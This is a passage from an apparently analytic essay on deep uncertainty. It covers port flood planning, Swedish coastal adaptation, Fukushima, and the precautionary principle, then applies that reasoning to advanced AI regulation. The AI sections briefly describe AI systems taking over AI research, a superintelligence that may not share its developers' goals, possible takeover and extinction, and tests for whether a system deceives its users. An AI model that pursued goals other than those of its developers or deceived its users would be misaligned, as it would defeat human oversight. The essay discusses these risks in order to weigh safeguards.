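- the rate of any abrupt extra rise, for example from faster ice loss (0 to 30 millimetres a year)
- the year in which it begins (2010 to 2100)
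- the spread of hourly water levels around the yearly average (today's spread to 10% more)
- the life of the terminal (30 to 100 years)
- the yearly chance of flooding that would force the port to rebuild (5% to 50%).

They then asked under what future conditions the port would benefit from having hardened, and used a computer to test 500 combinations of the five quantities. Hardening passed the cost–benefit test in 173 of them, and in a few it saved up to 20 times its cost. The researchers chose the combinations to cover the whole range of possibilities, not to reflect how likely each one is, so the results do not show that hardening has a 35% chance of paying off.

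A search through the results showed that hardening nearly always paid when three conditions were met. The abrupt rise had to be early and fast, at least 14 millimetres a year if it began in 2010 and 23 if it began in 2040. The terminal had to last at least 50 years, and the spread of water levels had to grow by about 3%. Of the 113 cases that met all three conditions, 109 passed the test. The port's tolerance for flooding made little difference. Sriver and colleagues compared the average savings in these cases with the average in all the others, and calculated that the port should harden only if it considered this scenario at least 7% likely.

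Their second question was whether the scenario was at least 7% likely. The scenario implied about 2 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, near the top of the range in some projections at the time. Two sets of projections gave the condition on abrupt rise a probability of 14% and 16%. For the scenario to reach 7%, the other two conditions would each need a probability of at least about 67%. But the port had never kept a terminal for more than 50 years, and the scenario's increase in water-level spread was at the high end of the evidence. If each of these conditions had an even chance, the scenario's probability would be at most 4%. The port could therefore reasonably decide not to harden this terminal, though an extended analysis of four facilities found one where hardening might be worthwhile.

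For comparison, the researchers ran a full probabilistic analysis, which led to the same recommendation. They gave the two sets of projections equal weight, assigned probabilities to the other uncertain quantities and repeated the calculation for different lifespans for the terminal. The chance that hardening would be worth its cost stayed below about 1% for lifespans of up to 50 years and reached only 16% at 100 years.

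The two methods agreed, so the study is not evidence that Robust Decision Making leads to better decisions. Sriver and colleagues claim the more modest advantage that the port can see which uncertainties matter and how weak the evidence on them is. They also cite earlier studies in which the two methods led to quite different strategies.

A Bayesian could object that the method only postpones using probabilities. The 7% threshold comes from weighting all sampled futures within each group equally, and the final step multiplies three probabilities as if they were independent. If warming made both rapid ice loss and larger storm surges more likely, the true chance of the scenario would be higher than that product. This criticism is fair, but the postponement is still useful because two officials who put the scenario at 1% and 4% can agree not to harden the terminal without settling who is right.

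The port study is also relevant to the dispute about early warnings. In their *Responses to Community Comments* (2024), addressed to Lempert among others, Lipscomb and his co-authors accept unlikely processes in planning but object to including those that scientists understand too poorly to project. The port study included one such process, abrupt ice loss, and still recommended against spending the money, so taking a poorly understood danger into account does not have to mean overreacting to it.

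The method is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. The port could lose at most the value of a terminal. If a disaster would cost 100,000 times as much as the precaution, the precaution is worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 100,000. Experts who disagree about whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 will then also disagree about whether to take the precaution, and there may be no evidence that could settle the question.

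### What planners do

Most planners do not use any such method. In *Lost in Projection*, Curran, Hardaway and Logan (2026) reviewed 39 climate risk assessments, nearly all from coastal cities. About half presented sea-level rise as deeply uncertain somewhere in the document. But of the 24 decisions the reviewers could identify, 17 (71%) relied on a single future, and only two used methods designed for deep uncertainty. Glasgow, for example, explored several scenarios but based its plan on the high-emissions one alone, as a precaution.

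Curran and colleagues say that choosing a high scenario creates an "illusion of robustness". It protects a city up to one level of hazard, but that level may not be a true worst case, and if it is too high, the city may spend too much or move people unnecessarily. Their sample is small, with 17 decisions from 10 public documents in English. Using a single number is not always a mistake, because a sea wall has to have one height. But it matters whether anyone considered what would happen if the sea rose more or less than expected.

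Carlsson Kanyama, Wikman-Svahn and Mossberg Sonnek had seen much the same in Sweden. Their 2019 paper, *We want to know where the line is*, studied five cases of planning by companies and public authorities. The planners typically did not embrace uncertainty, start from local vulnerabilities or aim for plans that would work in many possible futures.

The researchers then tried to teach a different approach through three six-hour workshops in each of three coastal municipalities, described in *Insights from Testing a Modified Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways Approach* (Carstens, Mossberg Sonnek and colleagues, 2019), which Wikman-Svahn co-wrote. Officials decided how often they could accept different kinds of flooding and worked out how far the sea could rise before flooding exceeded each limit. They then drew up sequences of measures to take as the water rose. In an example from Wester's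 *Robust municipal decision making* (2021), one municipality could accept flood damage to property once a century, but wanted rescue services to lose access no more than once in a thousand years.

The officials gained confidence in dealing with uncertainty, but then used it to argue for higher fixed defences. In Danderyd, near Stockholm, they chose to build new houses 3 metres above the present sea level and add an embankment. Swedish law partly explains this. A detailed development plan must set fixed rules, and a municipality can reserve land for future defences but cannot use the plan to make anyone build them. Existing recommendations also encourage planners to settle on one number. Stockholm county recommends a minimum foundation level of 2.7 metres, and a builder who follows that recommendation has little reason to consider 3 metres.

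Wedin and Wikman-Svahn (2021), in *A Value Sensitive Scenario Planning Method*, tried to weaken this habit among planners from southern Sweden, where the land is not rising fast enough to offset the rising sea. Over five workshops, the planners looked 200 years ahead, built five scenarios and discussed what they would want to protect in each. In the scenarios with the most sea-level rise, they concluded that walls would not be enough and people would have to move. The participants found the exercise useful, but they were a small group recruited through the researchers' contacts. The method also gives no guidance for when values conflict, such as when protecting the community restricts individual freedom.

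### The difficulty with flexible plans

The usual alternative to a high wall is to build a modest defence, leave room to raise it, monitor the sea and act when the water reaches an agreed level. The case for waiting is strong because fixed protection against 2 or 3 metres of sea-level rise is often very expensive and politically contentious.

Wikman-Svahn sees the appeal of such plans, but he and his co-authors warn in *The flexibility gamble* (Metzger, Carlsson Kanyama et al., 2021) that a flexible plan works only if somebody keeps watching for decades and still has the money and authority to act. Swedish public agencies merge, close and hand responsibilities to one another. "The Transport Administration may not exist in 30 years," one civil servant told the researchers. One consultant said that in a small municipality, the person in charge of planning may also look after the ski lift. In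 a national survey, three-quarters of municipalities said they lacked the resources to monitor buildings as the law already requires.

Planners therefore had a reason to prefer fixed defences, even when they agreed that flexible ones were better in theory. Metzger and colleagues chose Sweden because its public administration is unusually effective, and they expect the problem to be worse in most other countries. Few flexible plans have run long enough to show whether they work, so their evidence is about the conditions such plans need. They still consider flexible plans worth developing, but think it is "perilous" to assume that flexibility makes a plan robust.

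Simulations in 2008 gave TEPCO a signal that its defences were too low, but the company took no action for nearly three years. A fair comparison between building a high wall now and building a low one that can be raised later would have to include the chance that nobody acts on such a signal.

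## The burden of proof and what his arguments imply for advanced AI

TEPCO doubted simulations that predicted a larger tsunami, and it kept the Fukushima plant running with its old defences while those simulations went unchecked. In effect, the burden of proof lay on anyone who believed in the larger tsunami, meaning that they had to produce the evidence and would lose the argument without it. If the regulator had required TEPCO to show that the site was safe from flooding, the same doubtful simulations would have counted against the company.

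### How value judgements enter risk assessment

Wikman-Svahn (2012), in *Radiation protection issues related to the use of nuclear power*, lists the influence of uncertainty and value judgements on scientific risk assessments first among four central ethical problems. He explains this influence in a talk, *Why Philosophy-of-Science Is Important When Assessing the Outlook for the Ice Sheets*. Scientists rely on values such as simplicity and explanatory power, which philosophers call epistemic because they concern knowledge. Moral and social values also affect science from outside, for instance by determining which experiments scientists may perform on people. The controversial question is whether they also belong inside science, where researchers decide what to conclude.

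Wikman-Svahn thinks they do, and relies on an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner published in 1953. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no hypothesis is completely certain. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. His example compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of pencils has no defects. It is reasonable to demand more evidence about the drug.

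Some invented numbers show how far the standard can move. Let p be the probability that the product is bad, and suppose that wrongly passing it would be F times as costly as wrongly rejecting it. Passing it has the lower expected cost only if

p × F < 1 − p, or p < 1/(1 + F).

If F is 4 for the pencils, the manufacturer can ship them when the chance of a defect is below 20%. If F is 999 for the drug, the chance of a lethal dose has to be below 0.1%. Chemists can estimate that chance, but F depends partly on how much a death matters compared with the loss of a useful medicine.

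A Bayesian would reply that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report p and let somebody else choose F. Wikman-Svahn answers that scientists cannot report everything, so they have to choose what to report. In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave "likely" ranges for sea-level rise by 2100. It could instead have said that the rise would very likely be less than 2 metres or, with high confidence, less than 80 metres. Its 2007 report gave no upper bound, and he counts that omission as a value judgement too, because decision-makers may misinterpret it. His reply shows that values affect which numbers scientists publish, but not that values should change the numbers themselves.

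He adds that researchers writing journal articles make the same kinds of choices. Their judgements pass into official assessments and from there into policy, often without anyone noticing. KTH lists a 2021 book chapter by him on this subject, "The flow of values in environmental risk assessments".

In *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?* (2022), Undorf, Pulkkinen and colleagues, including Wikman-Svahn, divided the assessment process into five steps, from choosing a question to publishing the answer, and found value judgements at every step. But they also found a limit to Rudner's argument. A scientist building a climate model usually cannot foresee how a technical choice will affect the final estimate, so it is difficult to deliberately favour the less harmful error. The consequences of a mistake are easier to anticipate at the beginning and end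 of the process.

In 2013 the IPCC called a climate sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", a term that on its scale covers probabilities of up to 10%. Few people would ignore a 10% chance of a house fire. Undorf and colleagues cite the climate scientist Rowan Sutton, who argues that such terms encourage policymakers to ignore the possibility.

Letting values into science is dangerous if scientists use them to reach the conclusion they want. In *The value of values in climate science* (2022), Pulkkinen, Undorf and colleagues, including Wikman-Svahn, reject this use of values but treat attention to the consequences of error as a mark of good science. Stamenkovic is stricter, arguing in *Straightening the ‘value-laden turn’* (2024) that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims.

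This disagreement matters less for regulation than it may seem, because a regulator can use one standard for calling a hazard proven and another for acting on it. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, remark that it would be a strange coincidence if the two standards always matched. Researchers in pure science generally treat a false alarm as worse than a missed effect, but for an environmental regulator, mistaking a highly toxic substance for a harmless one may be the worse error. An official who waits for scientific proof has therefore also made a value judgement that missing a real hazard is not bad enough to justify acting earlier.

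Choosing who bears the burden of proof is an ethical decision for the same reason. If nobody has tested a product, the rule determines whether society risks allowing a harmful product or blocking a useful one. Facts can help us estimate how likely and how harmful each error is, but they cannot determine how to weigh a death against a lost benefit.

### Objections to the precautionary principle

In the 2002 paper, Wikman-Svahn's collaborators Martin Peterson and Sven Ove Hansson, together with their colleagues, reply to several charges against precaution. Wikman-Svahn did not co-write the paper.

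Critics often call the precautionary principle too vague to apply. Sandin and colleagues admit that it is vaguer than older rules, which courts and agencies have had time to interpret. They propose to make it precise by filling in the details of a sentence: if there is a threat, which is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. A legislator has to specify which threats count, how much evidence is enough, what action to take, and whether the action is compulsory or merely permitted. Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation specified how much evidence was enough by requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation".

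Another objection is that precaution would forbid almost everything. Sweden's national fishermen's association warned that the principle could end all fishing. Either taking a day off or going to work could conceivably start a world war. Sandin and colleagues reply that the principle requires some evidence of danger, not just an imaginable story. They also suggest that regulators ignore probabilities below a certain cut-off. Their example is a food additive with a 1 in 10^19 chance of giving a person cancer over a lifetime. Even if all 8 billion people ate it, the expected number of cancers would be less than one billionth.

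However, a cut-off based on probability alone can conflict with Wikman-Svahn's condition that the expected harm must stay small. The food additive passes both tests, but a one in a million chance of a disaster that kills a billion people could fall below the cut-off even though the expected harm is 1,000 deaths.

Precaution can also create new risks. A ban on pesticides may lead to crop failure and famine, and money spent on one danger cannot be spent on another. Sandin and colleagues answer that every decision rule gives bad results if officials define the problem too narrowly. They want regulators to apply precaution to precautionary measures as well.

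This answer is sensible, but it means the principle settles fewer decisions. If the pesticide and the ban could both cause serious harm, an official has to compare the harms, and the instruction to be careful provides no method for doing so. Peterson later turned against the principle in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, he argues that it conflicts with well-established requirements on rational choice and can at most guide beliefs or serve as a principle about other principles.

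### Wikman-Svahn on new technology

Wikman-Svahn has sometimes written about technologies whose effects are hard to predict. In *Assessing socially disruptive technological change*, Carlsen, Dreborg, Hansson, Wikman-Svahn and colleagues (2010) point out that society and a disruptive technology change each other as they develop, which makes it hard to advise decision-makers. They propose four principles for such advice and find that no existing method satisfies all of them. They outline a better method, "multiple expertise interaction", which combines parts of earlier ones, including interdisciplinary groups. Philosophers still debate which technologies count as socially disruptive. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) offer a new definition and discuss examples as different as deepfakes, cultured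 meat and birth control.

His 2014 article on robots for civil protection is closer to AI in subject, but his 2016 chapter with Patrik Baard on geoengineering may be closer in its reasoning. The chapter is about residual obligations, which are what people still owe after failing to meet an earlier duty. For example, someone who cannot keep a promise may owe an apology or compensation. In the same way, a world that does not cut its emissions might owe future generations geoengineering. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the failure to cut emissions arises because doing so conflicts with other demands, but Wikman-Svahn and Baard still reject geoengineering, partly because of its risks.

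Some people argue similarly that AI should be developed quickly because it might cure diseases or solve problems that governments have neglected. If the chapter's reasoning applies to AI, that neglect would not by itself justify a dangerous remedy. But AI also has many uses besides repairing past failures, so the chapter's reasoning does not provide a general verdict on AI.

### The dispute over advanced AI

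The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues for restraint in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*. He expects AI systems to take over much of AI research, perhaps within a few years, and thinks the resulting feedback could then produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within months. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would have the goals its developers want. He thinks intelligence alone would not fix this, because a system can understand human values without sharing them.

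He wants legislators to intervene, and he rejects the idea that competition makes the race unstoppable. Because dangerous superintelligence does not exist yet, people can still choose not to build it. His essay implies something like the strong precautionary principle, where developers would have to solve the problem of goals before they build the system, but the essay does not set out a legal test.

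Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, expect a slower transition. They distinguish the intelligence of an individual from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. Human techne has improved enormously over history, although human intelligence has hardly changed. They argue that if machines overtake people in techne, the change will probably be prolonged, and human organisations could control the machines. A slow transition under human control would make catastrophe less likely and give regulators more time to respond to early accidents. Their argument is a weaker reason for confidence if AI systems can use the tools and institutions through which human techne grew.

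Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) instead criticise the standard of argument. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and found many bold claims with little support. Authors often moved from current AI to conscious or all-powerful machines without explaining how one would lead to the other, and hardly any discussed the chips, money and political conditions that AI development needs. Bareis and colleagues also distrust the probabilities in this literature, because a number sounds objective even when it is a guess.

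They also worry about who benefits from the story. AI companies can raise their value by hyping powerful AI, and talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing and made AI companies legally liable, drew a similar complaint about speculative threats before the governor vetoed it. Safety rules could also protect large companies from competition, since they can pay for tests more easily than small rivals can.

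A company's motive for giving a warning is a reason to check the warning, but doesn't make it false. The review is also limited because its authors searched the databases in September 2024, so the papers they found could not take account of the rapid progress since then. They accept that nobody can prove or disprove these scenarios in advance, only judge how plausible they are. If they are right, any workable rule has to require less than proof, because requiring proof of danger before any restriction would always favour the developers, however plausible the danger became, and requiring proof of complete safety would always favour the critics of AI.

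### Expected harm, imposed risk and ignored warnings

The applications to AI that follow are inferences from Wikman-Svahn's arguments, not his own views.

His argument about small radiation doses would count against exempting an AI system just because the risk to each person is small. Suppose a system has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. The expected harm is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths.

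Risks from successive systems also add up. If companies release a hundred systems and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%, even though each release looks fairly safe when a regulator examines it separately.

For radiation, regulators can put numbers into such a calculation because researchers have followed atomic bomb survivors and nuclear workers for decades. There is no comparable dose-response data for AI from which to extrapolate the risk of a new system. Tests can show whether a system deceives its users or helps with a cyberattack, but estimating the probability of extinction from those results requires a theory of how the catastrophe would happen. This seriously weakens the analogy and partly supports Bareis and colleagues' complaint about false precision.

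The distinction between imposed and chosen risks applies more easily to advanced AI. Häggström objects that a few thousand developers are putting eight billion people in danger. A person can refuse to use a chatbot but cannot opt out of a catastrophe that affects everyone. Most people also lack the knowledge to judge the danger. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom set two conditions for holding people responsible for a risk, control and knowledge, and most people meet neither. Developers have much more of both, so the responsibility-catering theory would support making them pay for safety tests and other protection.

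It supports stopping them less clearly, because some of the badly off people it favours, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover, could lose the most from a delay. So it matters whether the benefits would reach these people.

Requiring developers to fund the evidence is also different from letting them choose it. If Wikman-Svahn is right about how values pass from research into policy, a company that designs its own tests will build its own view of the two errors into the results. It may choose which dangers to test for, how hard to look and when to stop. A regulator could keep the burden of proof on the company but have outsiders set the standard and run some of the tests.

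The black elephant, a danger that people ignore despite evidence, fits AI only partly. Häggström notes that in 1951 Alan Turing already expected machines to take control, and that AI researchers mostly ignored the idea for half a century. Leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn of disaster. But Fukushima had physical evidence in the layers of sediment from earlier tsunamis, while a warning from Hinton is evidence that an informed person is worried, and its value depends on his reasons. Politicians have not entirely ignored the subject either. The president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a 2023 speech. Whether or not they call AI a black elephant, regulators can learn from Fukushima by setting a deadline for checking a warning and deciding beforehand what happens if nobody meets it.

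### What probability would justify a delay?

The test from the Port of Los Angeles study, how likely a bad future must be for a precaution to pay, also works for a delay in releasing or training an AI system. A delay is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C.

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the delay, r is the share of that probability that the delay would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the delay. The two sides are equal when p = C/(r × L).

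Suppose a new AI system would save a million lives a year, and that a delay of three months would therefore cost 250,000 lives. Count the loss in a catastrophe as the 8 billion people now alive. These numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on:

| Share of the risk that the delay removes (r) | Probability of catastrophe above which the delay pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
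| 0.1% | 3% |

Published estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. Among the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, one suggests that building AI systems around language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. At a probability of 0.05%, the three-month delay would be worthwhile if it removed a tenth of the risk but not if it removed a hundredth. At 50%, it would be worthwhile in every row.

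People who disagree about p may therefore still agree on a delay that sacrifices little and allows a useful test. They will find it harder to agree on a long halt, which sacrifices more. Häggström's argument makes r difficult to estimate too. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, three extra months may achieve very little. That could be a reason to stop for much longer, or to work on research that would make a delay more useful.

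The port could measure its loss in money, but there is no agreed value for extinction. Counting 8 billion deaths leaves out everyone who might have lived later. If those future lives count and there would be a hundred times as many of them, the thresholds in the table fall to about a hundredth of their size. Some philosophers think people have strong duties to distant generations, and others find the idea absurd. With a large enough L, even a tiny and very speculative p would justify almost any delay, so a regulator who counts future lives also needs a standard for deciding which scenarios to take seriously.

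Delay can also increase the danger. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5% and a delay would remove a hundredth of that risk. The probability would fall by 0.05 percentage points, equivalent to 4 million fewer expected deaths. But if a careful company waits while a careless one takes the lead, and this adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, the benefit disappears. A delay that binds all the leading developers would be less likely to have this effect, but harder to arrange and enforce.
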